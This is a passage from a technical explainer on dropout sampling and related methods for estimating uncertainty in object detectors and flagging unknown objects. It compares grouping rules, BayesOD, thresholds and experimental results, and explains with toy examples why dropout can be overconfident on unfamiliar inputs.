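In the earlier example with 80 correct detections and 12 elephants labelled as cows, the test rejected 10 of each. Counting only the elephants as errors, the uncertainty error is ½ × 10/80 + ½ × 2/12, or 14.6%. Guessing gives 50%. Miller and colleagues report the minimum over all thresholds. Finding it requires knowing which detections are correct, so a system with a threshold fixed in advance will usually do somewhat worse.

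They also measured the area under two precision–recall curves. AUPR-In treats correct detections as the positive class, which the system should accept, and AUPR-Out treats errors as the positive class, which it should reject. In the elephant example, 70 of the 72 accepted detections are correct, a precision of 0.97, but only 10 of the 20 rejected detections are errors, a precision of 0.50. AUPR-In can therefore be very high when errors are rare, even if the system rejects many correct detections for each error it catches. Miller and colleagues consider AUPR-Out more informative for robots, which may act on an error.

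#### What the comparison found

The table shows results for ordinary SSD, the best version of each clustering method, and the 2017 rule, which uses IoU alone. The first four numeric columns give minimum uncertainty error as a percentage, so lower is better.

| Method | Known classes only | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | All data | AUPR-Out, near unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD, one pass | 22.7 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 21.6 | 52.5 |
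| Sequential, IoU 0.95 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 58.8 |
| Sequential, IoU 0.95 and same label | 21.6 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 17.5 | 66.7 |
| Exclusive sequential, IoU 0.9 and same label | 20.7 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 62.7 |
| Hungarian, exponential cost and same label | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.8 | 18.3 | 59.5 |
| HDBSCAN, box corners | 21.3 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 19.8 | 54.8 |

Sequential clustering with an IoU threshold of 0.95 and matching labels did best overall. Compared with ordinary SSD, it cut the uncertainty error from 21.6% to 17.5% on all data, from 23.5% to 17.8% on near unknowns, and from 16.2% to 9.9% on far unknowns. It also raised mAP from 53.0 to 56.6, whereas some of the poorer grouping rules gave a lower mAP than ordinary SSD.

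On near unknowns, the best grouping rule lowered the uncertainty error by 5.7 percentage points, but HDBSCAN lowered it by only 0.8. Poor grouping can therefore lose most of the benefit of 20 passes. Every method, including ordinary SSD, scored better on far unknowns, so a test on underwater scenes is a poor guide to how a detector will handle an unfamiliar animal in a field.

#### Why matching labels worked better than KL divergence

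The same-label rule keeps overlapping objects of different classes apart, such as the cow and the horse in the example. KL divergence should do this too, but it usually helped little and sometimes made the results worse than IoU alone. Miller and colleagues suggest that dropout changes the full list of scores too much for the comparison to be useful, while the winning label is more stable.

For sequential clustering, they subtracted the KL divergence from the IoU and lowered the threshold by 0.1, so a threshold of 0.95 became 0.85. Suppose two passes put a box in the same place, and their scores for cow and one other class are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The IoU is 1 and the divergence is at least 0.23, so the similarity is at most 0.77, which is below 0.85, and the boxes go into different groups. Both passes favour cow, and the uncertainty estimate should capture the difference in their scores,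 but separating the boxes removes that difference from the estimate.

The same-label rule also removes some useful disagreement. If half the passes call an elephant a cow and half call it a horse, the rule splits the boxes into two groups, and each group then looks certain. The rule still helped overall in this comparison, where adding it to an IoU threshold of 0.95 reduced the uncertainty error on near unknowns from 19.5% to 17.8%. The result could differ for a detector whose winning label changes more often between passes.

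#### One box per pass

A pass should ideally return one box per object, so it seems sensible to allow only one box from each pass in a group. The two methods with this restriction had the lowest uncertainty errors on known classes, and the exclusive sequential method had the highest mAP in the table (58.0). Without the restriction, sequential clustering sometimes merges boxes from the same pass that belong to different objects, which raises the uncertainty of correct detections.

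However, the unrestricted method did better on unknown objects. The near and far images contained no known objects, so every detection was an error, and a wrong merge that raised a detection's uncertainty could only help the score. The advantage may be smaller when known and unknown objects, such as a cow and an elephant, appear in the same image.

Later work on a different kind of detector also favoured the unrestricted method. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) used a transformer-based detector that can produce five sets of detections in one pass, and grouped the boxes sequentially by label with an IoU threshold of 0.7. Allowing each group only one box from each set made the results slightly worse, because a set sometimes contained two boxes on one object and the extra box became a false detection.

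Müller and colleagues also grouped boxes sequentially by overlap and label. Grouping remains difficult in crowded 3D scenes, where *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports poor results for both dropout sampling and deep ensembles.

### Passes that miss the object

The 2017 algorithm averages scores only over the passes that produced a box, which leaves out the passes where the detector had the lowest confidence. If a cow gets a score of 0.9 in each of 2 passes and no box in the other 18, its mean score is 0.9, the same as if all 20 passes had found it with that score. Requiring a minimum number of boxes per observation would remove such cases, but it would also remove some real objects that are hard to see.

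Yang, Popović and colleagues adjust for missing boxes by multiplying the highest score in a group by the share of the five sets that contributed a box. They count the share as 1 if the group has more than five boxes. An object with a top score of 0.9 that appears in two sets gets 0.9 × 2/5 = 0.36.

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, adjusting the highest score reduced the average gap between confidence and precision from 13.4% to 10.4%. Mean scores had a gap of 14.1% and were generally too low for how often the detections were correct. These tests covered only known classes, so they don't establish whether the detector finds unknown objects in fewer sets.

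Another option is to keep the most confident box in each group and discard the rest, as *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) does with boxes from two detectors that both use dropout. This avoids averaging the scores of different objects, but it doesn't separate objects that were wrongly merged. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, it would keep either the cow or the horse, with a score of 0.98, and discard the other.

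### Fusing boxes before suppression

All these methods apply non-maximum suppression or an equivalent step within each pass before grouping the boxes. *BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) argues that suppression discards most of the information in the overlapping boxes, and it combines those boxes instead of deleting them.

BayesOD builds on RetinaNet, which starts from a fixed grid of boxes called anchors. For each anchor, the network predicts class scores and an adjusted box. The anchors are the same in every pass, so BayesOD can average each anchor's predictions over all passes without matching boxes between passes. Harakeh and colleagues used 10 passes.

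The spread of an anchor's box over the passes gives a covariance matrix for epistemic uncertainty, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. BayesOD also trains the network to predict a covariance matrix for aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by a partly hidden edge. It averages the predicted matrices over the passes and adds the result to the epistemic matrix.

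Next, BayesOD groups anchors whose boxes overlap. If anchor i has a mean box bᵢ and a covariance matrix Cᵢ, the final box b and its covariance C are

C = (Σᵢ Cᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹

b = C Σᵢ Cᵢ⁻¹ bᵢ

Boxes with less uncertainty have more influence on the fused box. If one anchor predicts an object's left edge at 100 with a variance of 4, and another predicts it at 106 with a variance of 8, the fused edge is at 102 with a variance of 2.7.

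Disagreement between anchors doesn't increase the final uncertainty, because the formula for C does not include the positions. The fused variance would still be 2.7 if the second anchor put the edge at 160. The formula also assumes that the anchors are independent measurements, but neighbouring anchors use nearly the same pixels, so the fused variance may be too small.

To estimate class probabilities, BayesOD draws 30 random labels from each anchor's average scores and counts the labels across the group. If three anchors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for cow, they contribute about 27, 24 and 12 cow labels out of 90, so the final cow probability is about 0.70. A small prior count for each class changes this slightly. This is close to a plain average, so merging anchors from a cow and a horse would again create false uncertainty.

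#### How much BayesOD gains

Harakeh and colleagues compared BayesOD with four other methods, including grouping boxes after suppression, as Miller and colleagues did. They calculated separate uncertainty errors for the class and the box, using the entropy of each. On COCO, BayesOD had a box uncertainty error of 30.2%, compared with 45.3% for grouping after suppression. The difference in class uncertainty error was smaller, 24.1% compared with 28.7%.

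Replacing only BayesOD's box fusion with standard non-maximum suppression raised the box error to 43.2% but the class error only to 25.1%. Removing only dropout slightly lowered the box error, to 28.9%, and raised the class error to 25.6%. Fusion therefore helped mainly with box uncertainty, and dropout contributed little to either box or class uncertainty.

The comparison also put the older method at a disadvantage, because Harakeh and colleagues grouped boxes at an IoU of 0.5 for all methods, far below the 0.95 that Miller and colleagues had recommended. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) later tested grouping after suppression at 0.9. On driving scenes, BayesOD with dropout still scored higher, 36.0% to 18.2%, on a measure that rewards accurate probabilities for both class and box position. But the two methods gave correct detections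 about equally good class probabilities, with a slight advantage for grouping after suppression.

Neither test measured errors on unknown objects separately. An open-set error is a wrong class label, so the small differences in class uncertainty matter more for these errors than the large differences in box uncertainty.

### Box variance as spatial uncertainty

Grouped boxes also provide a measure of spatial uncertainty, which is uncertainty about an object's position and size. The 2017 algorithm can compute it as the covariance of the box coordinates in an observation, though Miller and colleagues did not use it in their experiments at the time. They suggested that a robot could use it when mapping object positions.

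In the 2018 comparison, Miller and colleagues summed the variances of each box's coordinates and compared the totals for accurate and inaccurate boxes. They counted a box as accurate if its IoU with a real object of the same class was at least 0.7, and as inaccurate if it was at most 0.3. After sequential clustering, accurate boxes had low variance. Inaccurate boxes had higher variance on average, but some also had low variance. The Hungarian method and HDBSCAN gave many accurate boxes high variance because they had no similarity threshold, so a single misplaced box could join a group and increase its variance.

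Wrong merges inflate spatial uncertainty as well as entropy. In the cow and horse example, the left edge has a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels within the cow observation and 9.1 pixels after the merge. A strict IoU threshold can make spatial uncertainty too low. If all pairs of boxes 200 pixels wide must reach an IoU of 0.95, sideways shifts can produce a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 pixels. When an object's boxes vary widely in position across passes, the software splits them into several tight groups, each with low variance. This may be one reason why some inaccurate boxes had low spatial uncertainty.

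The variance is also hard to estimate from a few boxes, and outliers affect it strongly. For these reasons, the 2020 review recommends training the network to predict box variance directly. *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* found that predicted variances indicated the quality of a detection better than softmax scores did, but using them to merge the boxes brought no significant improvement over using confidence.

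A more basic limitation of spatial uncertainty is that it can be low for an unknown object with clear edges. Every pass may draw nearly the same box around an elephant in plain view and still label it a cow.

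## Rejecting uncertain detections and what the experiments found

After grouping the boxes, Miller and colleagues reject every observation whose entropy exceeds the threshold θ. The system can then remove the rejected observation from the output and ignore the object, or keep it with the label "unknown".

Converting θ to class scores makes its strictness easier to judge. If only two classes share the score, an entropy of 0.1 nats means scores of about 0.98 and 0.02, 0.25 means about 0.93 and 0.07, and 0.64 means about 0.66 and 0.34. The entropy for two classes cannot exceed 0.693, so a test with θ at 0.7 or above will accept an elephant that is labelled cow in half the passes and horse in the other half. Miller and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 2.5. At 2.5, the test rejects an observation only if more than 12 classes share the score.

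### Choosing a threshold without unknown objects

A developer who had labelled images of unknown objects could pick the threshold θ that best separates those objects from correct detections. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* criticizes methods that use such labels for violating the definition of the open-set task. A threshold chosen using some unknown objects, such as elephants, may also fail to catch others, such as forklifts.

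A developer using only known classes can still control how many correct detections the test rejects. If 1,000 detections on validation images are correct, and 950 of them have an entropy of 0.4 or less, then θ = 0.4 rejects 5% of correct detections. The developer cannot tell from this how many unknown objects the test will catch.

Misclassified known objects can serve as stand-ins for unknown ones. Suppose the validation images also produce 100 wrong detections, such as horses labelled as cows, and the developer compares three thresholds:

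| θ | Correct detections rejected | Wrong detections accepted | Uncertainty error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 350 of 1,000 | 10 of 100 | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 100 | 25.0% |

The uncertainty error, which averages the two error rates, is lowest at 0.3. A developer who cares more about open-set errors than about losing correct detections of cows can give the accepted errors more weight, which here would favour 0.2.

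The weakness of this approach is that the detector may get horses and elephants wrong for different reasons. Many errors on known objects come from blur, distance or partly hidden animals, where the class scores are spread out. An elephant in plain view can get a much more confident score, and a θ tuned on blurry horses would accept it. The 2018 comparison of grouping rules is somewhat reassuring, because with the best rule, errors on known classes were harder to separate from correct detections than errors on near or far unknowns. But each result used its own best threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that a θ chosen on known classes would also work on unknown ones.

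A developer can approximate unknown objects more closely by leaving a class out of training. If the detector is trained without any images that contain sheep, for example, sheep become real unknowns that can be used to tune θ. This requires an extra round of training, and the resulting θ may not suit the final detector, which has learned sheep. Sheep are also near unknowns for a detector that knows cows and horses, so a threshold tuned on them may be stricter than far unknowns require.

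In their 2017 experiments, Miller and colleagues tried the whole range of thresholds θ on the test images instead of choosing one in advance. They reported results at selected points, such as the highest F1, so their figures show how well the method can perform with a well-chosen θ.

### Flags when unknown objects are rare

Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms if unknown objects are rare. Suppose a detector returns 10,000 detections, of which 200 fall on unknown objects, and a threshold rejects 90% of those 200 and 10% of the other 9,800. It flags 180 + 980 = 1,160 detections, and only 180 of them (15.5%) fall on unknown objects.

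In general, if p is the share of detections on unknown objects, t the share of those that the test rejects, and f the share of all other detections that it rejects, then

share of flags on unknown objects = p t / (p t + (1 − p) f)

If p were 20% instead of 2%, the same test would raise 2,600 flags, and 69% of them would be unknown objects. With p at 2%, f would have to fall from 10% to 1.8% for half the flags to be correct, while the test still caught as many unknown objects.

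The assumed test is already strong. If the uncertainties of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, its rates of 90% and 10% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.965, compared with 0.874 for the ordinary Faster R-CNN in the 2021 experiments. That detector lost about half its correct detections when it rejected 95% of open-set errors. In the example, if the other 9,800 detections were all correct, it would flag about 5,200 detections, of which 3.6% would be unknown objects.

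Whether this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Of the 8,840 detections that remain after rejection, only 20 fall on unknown objects, which is 0.2% instead of 2%. A robot that merely declines to pick up flagged objects loses a tenth of its known objects and makes far fewer mistakes. A car that brakes at every flag would be useless, because with 10 detections per image there would be more than one flag per image on average. Some of the 980 other flags will also be errors on known objects or background. The system is right to reject these, although doing so doesn't help it find unknown objects.

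### The first test of dropout sampling in a detector

Miller and colleagues trained SSD on COCO and tested it on SceneNet RGB-D, a collection of realistic computer-rendered rooms. They used 30,000 images, 30 from each of 1,000 scenes. The scenes contain 182 kinds of object, and 100 are outside the COCO classes, so unknown objects are far more common than in the example above. The researchers compared plain SSD, plain SSD with an entropy test on its ordinary softmax scores, and SSD with dropout sampling and an entropy test on the mean scores.

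| Detector | Best F1 | Precision | Recall | Open-set errors at best F1 | Open-set errors at F1 of 0.220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSD | 0.220 | 0.328 | 0.165 | 18,331 | 18,331 |
| Plain SSD with entropy test | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.160 | 12,638 | – |
| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | 0.270 | 0.364 | 0.214 | 20,991 | 8,225 |
| Dropout sampling, 20 passes | 0.292 | 0.364 | 0.244 | 24,922 | 8,313 |
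| Dropout sampling, 30 passes | 0.301 | 0.355 | 0.261 | 28,431 | 9,003 |
| Dropout sampling, 42 passes | 0.309 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 32,034 | 9,256 |

At the same F1 as plain SSD (0.220), dropout sampling with 10 passes made 8,225 open-set errors, 55% fewer than plain SSD's 18,331. At its best F1 with 42 passes, it made 32,034, 75% more than plain SSD. Dropout sampling can therefore appear to reduce or increase open-set errors, depending on which comparison is used.

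Both results hold because they come from different thresholds. Repeated passes find objects that one pass misses, so there are more observations to accept or reject. A strict θ rejects many observations and lets through fewer errors than plain SSD, with about the same F1. A lenient θ accepts most of the extra observations, including many on unknown objects.

The best F1 lies at a lenient threshold because, when F1 is low, accepting more detections can raise it even if most of them are wrong. Suppose a scene collection has 1,000 known objects, and a detector returns 200 correct and 400 false detections. Its F1 is 2 × 200 / (600 + 1,000) = 0.250. A looser threshold then accepts 100 more detections, of which only 20 are correct, yet F1 rises to 2 × 220 / (700 + 1,000) = 0.259. Extra detections raise F1 if the fraction that is correct exceeds half the current F1, which is only 15% at an F1 of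 about 0.3. A developer who wants few open-set errors should therefore not choose θ by maximising F1.

At the best F1 with 42 passes, recall was 68% higher than for plain SSD, but there were also 75% more open-set errors, so the number of open-set errors per correct detection barely changed.

#### How much comes from the entropy test

Dropout sampling adds both repeated passes and an entropy test, and the entropy test adds almost no computation. Using the test with plain SSD lowered open-set errors to 12,638 and raised F1 slightly to 0.227. This reduction in errors is more than half of that achieved with 10 passes, which left 8,225 errors at an F1 of 0.220. A slightly stricter threshold would lower plain SSD's F1 to 0.220 and should remove some more errors, so the advantage due to sampling alone is probably smaller than the difference between 12,638 and 8,225.

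Dropout sampling still had a clear advantage in recall. At plain SSD's precision of 32.8%, it raised recall by 12.3 percentage points, and at plain SSD's recall of 16.5%, it raised precision by 15.1 points. The entropy test without sampling could not recover objects that SSD had missed, but Miller and colleagues note that it had higher precision than dropout sampling at some low levels of recall, where a very cautious system would operate.

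The counting method may exaggerate the gain in recall. Every accepted observation with the right label counts as a true positive, even if several are of the same object, and the strict grouping threshold of 0.95 often splits one object into several observations. Suppose an image shows 10 known objects and the detector finds 2 of them. With one observation per object, recall is 2/10 = 0.20. With five observations per object, there are 10 true positives and 8 missed objects, so recall is 10/18 = 0.56. Splitting also inflates the error count, since an elephant with five accepted observations counts as five open-set errors. The totals don't separate repeated observations from newly found objects, so part of the rise to 32,034 may be repetition.

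#### More passes and larger groups

Extra passes helped mainly at lenient thresholds. When Miller and colleagues held open-set errors at 18,331, the number plain SSD made, F1 was 0.269 with 10 passes, 0.284 with 20, 0.286 with 30 and 0.285 with 42. Using 10 passes gave the fewest open-set errors when they held F1 at 0.220.

At 0.05 seconds a pass, 10 passes in sequence take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Running 42 passes takes 2.1 seconds, and the car travels 29 metres. For a system that must keep open-set errors low, these results give no reason to run more than 10 passes.

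Miller and colleagues also tried ignoring observations with fewer than 3, 5 or 10 boxes out of 42 passes. A minimum of 3 boxes lowered open-set errors slightly at any given F1, and higher minimums did no better. All three minimums reduced the highest F1 the detector could reach, and with a minimum of 10 it could perform worse than plain SSD. They recommend a low minimum or none.

#### Seventy-five images from a robot

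The second test used 75 photographs taken by a mobile robot in offices, a car park, a supermarket, a food court and other parts of a university campus. Miller and colleagues checked the detections by eye. At the same number of correct detections as plain SSD, dropout sampling made 21 fewer errors, counting both open-set errors and misclassified known objects. At the same number of errors, it made 363 more correct detections, nearly five per image, though Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be repeated detections of the same object.

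In one photograph, plain SSD correctly detected a person twice and labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. An entropy test at θ = 0.64 removed both detections of the person but left two of the refrigerator detections. With dropout sampling and the same θ, one detection of the person remained and no refrigerator detections did. This illustrates how sampling can help, but averaging changes the scale of the entropy, so a θ of 0.64 is not equally strict for both detectors. Plain SSD might have done better with a different threshold.

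### Contrary results with Faster R-CNN

In later tests, both Dhamija and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues found that dropout sampling did worse than the detector without it, according to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*. Joseph and colleagues measured mAP on VOC test images, then added an equal number of COCO images with unknown objects. The mAP of ordinary Faster R-CNN fell 4.8 points, from 81.9 to 77.1. Dropout sampling's mAP started at 78.2 and fell 7.1 points.

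*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* reports that dropout sampling does help Faster R-CNN if dropout is used only at test time. The paper's version has one dropout layer, with a drop rate of 0.5, near the end of the classification branch, and it labels a box as unknown if the entropy exceeds 0.25. The table gives results for a detector trained on VOC and tested on 5,000 VOC images plus 5,000 COCO images that contain objects from 20 other classes. Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce precision at a recall of 0.8, and lower values are better.

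| Detector | Open-set errors | Wilderness impact | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, confidence threshold 0.05 | 15,118 | 18.39 | 58.45 |
| Faster R-CNN, confidence threshold 0.1 | 11,941 | 18.83 | 57.91 |
| Dropout at test time, 1 pass | 18,227 | 15.26 | 56.60 |
| Dropout at test time, 10 passes | 13,327 | 16.91 | 58.24 |
| Dropout at test time, 30 passes | 12,868 | 16.98 | 58.35 |
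| Dropout at test time, 50 passes | 12,757 | 17.01 | 58.29 |

Thirty dropout passes reduced open-set errors by 15% with almost no loss of mAP. Raising the ordinary detector's confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced them by 21% without extra passes, but lowered mAP by half a point. The higher threshold left fewer open-set errors than 30 dropout passes on all seven test sets in the paper.

Wilderness impact gives the opposite ranking on all seven. It compares detectors at the same recall, so a detector can't improve it just by discarding low-scoring boxes. Dropout sampling therefore produced a modest gain that a higher confidence threshold did not. The comparison lacks an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the same entropy test, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required dropout. One result suggests that the repeated passes contributed little to the flagging itself. Average precision for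 the "unknown" label was highest with a single pass, at 5.67, and fell to 5.13 with 30.

Turning dropout off during training also undermines the Bayesian justification. In Gal and Ghahramani's argument, training under random masks fits the distribution q to the posterior. Without that training, the masks disrupt a network that wasn't trained to handle them, and their effect no longer estimates what a Bayesian network would predict. It may still be a useful sign of unfamiliarity, because a label that stays the same when half the features are removed probably has more support than one that changes.

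#### Why the results differ

Several differences between the experiments probably contributed, though none of these papers tests them separately. SSD's base network already included dropout, but Faster R-CNN needs it added, and adding it can reduce accuracy on known classes. In Joseph and colleagues' experiment, the version with dropout was 3.7 points worse before any unknown object appeared.

The effect of dropout also depends on where it is placed. In SSD, it comes before many of the layers that predict boxes, so repeated passes can find new objects. Plain SSD had a recall of only 0.165 on the rendered rooms, so it had much to gain from extra boxes. When dropout is only in the class branch of Faster R-CNN, every pass uses the same proposed regions, so recall does not improve in this way. This would explain why 30 passes left mAP almost unchanged for Faster R-CNN.

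The measures also assess different things. Miller and colleagues compared detectors at a chosen point on the curve of F1 against errors. mAP is calculated from detections ranked by class score, so an uncertainty estimate can improve it only by removing or reordering boxes. Poor grouping could have the same effect as a poor uncertainty estimate, since some grouping rules in the 2018 comparison pushed the mAP of SSD with dropout below that of ordinary SSD.

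### Monte Carlo stochastic depth

Müller and colleagues tested a variant that skips whole blocks of the network instead of single values. It works in residual networks, where each block computes a correction and adds it to its own input. If x is the input and F(x) the correction, the output with stochastic depth is

x + (b / p) F(x)

where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When b is 0, the block passes its input on unchanged. With x = 10, F(x) = 2 and a drop rate of 0.1, so that p = 0.9, the output is 12.2 in nine passes out of ten and 10 in the tenth. The average is 12, the same as without skipping. Ordinary stochastic depth stops the random skipping after training, and Monte Carlo stochastic depth continues it and runs several passes.

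The number of different networks can be small. With six blocks there are only 64 combinations, and at a drop rate of 0.2 all six blocks stay in place in 26% of passes. With 15 blocks at a rate of 0.05, 46% of passes skip nothing. Passes that skip nothing give identical outputs, so 20 passes may produce only about 12 different outputs.

Müller and colleagues tried drop rates from 0.01 to 0.25, confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.7, and several sets of layers. For each detector and method, they then picked the setting with the best balance of mAP and AUARC (area under the accuracy–rejection curve). AUARC is their name for the average precision that remains as the most uncertain detections are removed. The table shows the chosen settings for dropout and stochastic depth, all with 20 passes.

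| Detector | Method | Layers | Drop rate | Confidence threshold | mAP | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | All | 0.20 | 0.40 | 27.0 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | Layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 26.6 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | Last 15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 50.5 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | First 15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 49.6 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Dropout | Last 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 48.4 | 0.726 |
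| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | Last 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 46.3 | 0.784 |

Dropout gave slightly higher mAP on every detector, and stochastic depth gave higher AUARC. Müller and colleagues suggest that dropout's small disturbances preserve accuracy better, while stochastic depth skips whole blocks, which makes the passes differ enough to rank errors well. Confidence also matched accuracy more closely with stochastic depth on YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 6.0% to 3.5% on YOLOv8x, but it grew from 21.3% to 24.7% on Faster R-CNN.

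AUARC is a flawed measure of uncertainty because it also depends on the detector's precision. If the entropy values were random, removing detections in order of entropy would leave precision unchanged, and AUARC would equal that precision. A higher confidence threshold usually raises precision, and therefore AUARC, even if the entropy is no better. In the Faster R-CNN comparison, stochastic depth had a confidence threshold of 0.50 and dropout had 0.40, so a good deal of the difference between 0.741 and 0.680 may come from the threshold. When Müller and colleagues averaged over all workable settings, dropout was slightly ahead on Faster R-CNN, with AUARC values of 0.672 to 0.683 compared with 0.661 to 0.668, depending on the layers. Stochastic depth kept its lead on the other two detectors. The fairest single comparison is on RT-DETRx, where both methods used identical settings and stochastic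 depth gained 0.058 in AUARC but lost 2.1 points of mAP.

These comparisons are all between sampling methods. They don't include the entropy of one ordinary pass, so we can't tell from them whether 20 passes are worth the extra computation on these detectors.

DropBlock, which removes connected patches of features, reached the highest AUARC on RT-DETRx, 0.813, but only 42.0 mAP. Earlier researchers had recommended it partly because it removed mistakes such as a loaf of bread labelled as a sheep. Müller and colleagues also saw fewer false detections with DropBlock, but they attribute this to the detector becoming more cautious in general. Counting only open-set errors would therefore have made DropBlock look better than it was. In a street scene in bad weather, it missed cars that the other methods found.

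#### Unfamiliar styles

The last test used COCO-O, which shows known classes in unusual weather or as paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table gives the results for stochastic depth on some of these; dropout gave almost identical results. Entropy is in bits. Its formula differs between softmax and sigmoid detectors, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| Images | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Entropy | YOLOv8x: mAP | Entropy | RT-DETRx: mAP | Entropy |
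|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO | 26.6 | 0.646 | 49.1 | 0.0091 | 43.7 | 0.092 |
| Weather | 16.1 | 0.944 | 40.7 | 0.0099 | 38.0 | 0.094 |
| Handmade | 8.5 | 1.26 | 25.9 | 0.0101 | 26.3 | 0.114 |
| Sketch | 5.9 | 1.111 | 19.4 | 0.0103 | 20.0 | 0.104 |
| Tattoo | 5.4 | 1.375 | 14.8 | 0.0110 | 13.5 | 0.122 |

YOLOv8x lost 70% of its mAP between ordinary photographs and tattoos, while its entropy rose by 21%. RT-DETRx lost 69% and its entropy rose by 33%. Averaging over classes may also limit how much YOLOv8x's entropy can rise. Multiplying its averages by the 80 classes gives 0.73 bits per detection on ordinary images and 0.88 bits on tattoos, and a single class can contribute at most 1 bit. If nearly all the uncertainty is about one class, the average can't rise much further. The confidence threshold also narrows the range, because it removes many of the least certain boxes before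 anyone measures their entropy.

Even where entropy rose, it did not track accuracy closely. Faster R-CNN and RT-DETRx were less accurate on sketches than on handmade objects, yet their entropy was lower on sketches. Anyone using average entropy to judge the detectors' reliability would have wrongly concluded that they were more reliable on sketches.

COCO-O changes the style of the images but keeps the same classes. If a detector correctly labels a tattoo of a cow but with high entropy, the rejection test discards a correct detection. An elephant in an ordinary photograph is the opposite case, a new class in a familiar style. Higher entropy on tattoos is therefore at best indirect evidence that entropy would also rise for the elephant.

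## Why dropout sampling can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Dropout sampling can flag an elephant as unknown only if the masked networks disagree more about it than about a real cow. The method doesn't guarantee this, and the disagreement can be too small for several separate reasons.

### Masks around one solution

Dropout masks leave out some weights that fit the training data but give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model adds two weighted features and must output 5 when both features equal 1. In the training data the two always appear together, so any pair of weights that adds up to 5 fits, such as 5 and 0, 1 and 4, or 2.5 and 2.5. A Bayesian posterior covers all these pairs. Its samples agree on a familiar input, which has both features, but on an unfamiliar input with only the first feature, the three pairs give 5, 1 and 2.5.

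Training with dropout at a rate of 0.5 arrives at a single solution, in which each feature the mask keeps adds 3.3 to the output. On the familiar input, the four possible masks give 6.7, 3.3, 3.3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2.4. On the unfamiliar input, they give 3.3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Dropout sampling therefore assigns more uncertainty to the familiar input than to the unfamiliar one.

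A real detector trained on cows and horses has many overlapping features, so it can learn to give nearly the same answer for a cow under most dropout masks. Its answers for an unfamiliar animal, such as an elephant, may then vary more. But the masks only produce variations of one trained solution, so they miss other solutions that fit the cows and horses equally well.

### A spread that depends on the drop rate

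In the toy model, lowering the drop rate from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation from 2.4 to 1.1 on the familiar input and from 1.7 to 0.8 on the unfamiliar one. Both values fall by about half although the training data are the same, and the unfamiliar input still has the lower standard deviation when it should have the higher one. Walmsley and colleagues (2019) used dropout sampling in *Galaxy Zoo* to predict how volunteers would describe the shapes of galaxies, and also note that higher drop rates give higher uncertainty on average.

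More data need not reduce the spread of dropout predictions. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), considered training that minimises the average loss over the data plus a fixed penalty on the weights. Duplicating every training example does not change the average loss, so the learned weights and the distribution of dropout predictions stay the same. In a Bayesian model, the copies would count as further evidence and reduce the uncertainty.

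Osband and colleagues call this result "somewhat contrived". New photographs, unlike copies, would change the learned weights, but they would not change a drop rate that the developer has fixed in advance. The amount of masking therefore does not depend on the amount of evidence.

### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

Suppose a network is trained only to distinguish cows from horses, and three measurements describe each animal: bulk, neck smoothness and trunk length. A cow has the values (3, 2, 0) and an elephant has (3, 2, 5). The network keeps only the first two values, because trunk length doesn't help separate cows from horses. This projects points in three dimensions onto a plane, so the cow and the elephant, which were 5 units apart, land on the same point.

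Now let the difference between the cow and horse logits be the sum of the two remaining features, with dropout at a rate of 0.1. The cow score is 0.996 when both features are kept, 0.966 when only bulk is kept, 0.902 when only the neck value is kept, and 0.5 when both are dropped. The elephant gets the same scores under the same masks. Averaging over all the masks gives both animals a predictive entropy of 0.098 nats and a mutual information of 0.028 nats, so extra dropout passes cannot separate them.

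The elephant may even have more of the features that indicate a cow. If its bulk and neck values are 6 and 4, its entropy falls to 0.038 and its mutual information to 0.024, both lower than the cow's.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found this kind of overlap in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network's features for pictures of dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats, and a distance-based score on the features reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

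To estimate how much information about unfamiliarity the features of larger networks contain, they also trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real system could not do. On a difficult set of unknown classes, its AUROC was still below 0.95, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. Larger models therefore reduce the overlap between known and unknown features but don't remove it.

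### Regression with gaps in the data

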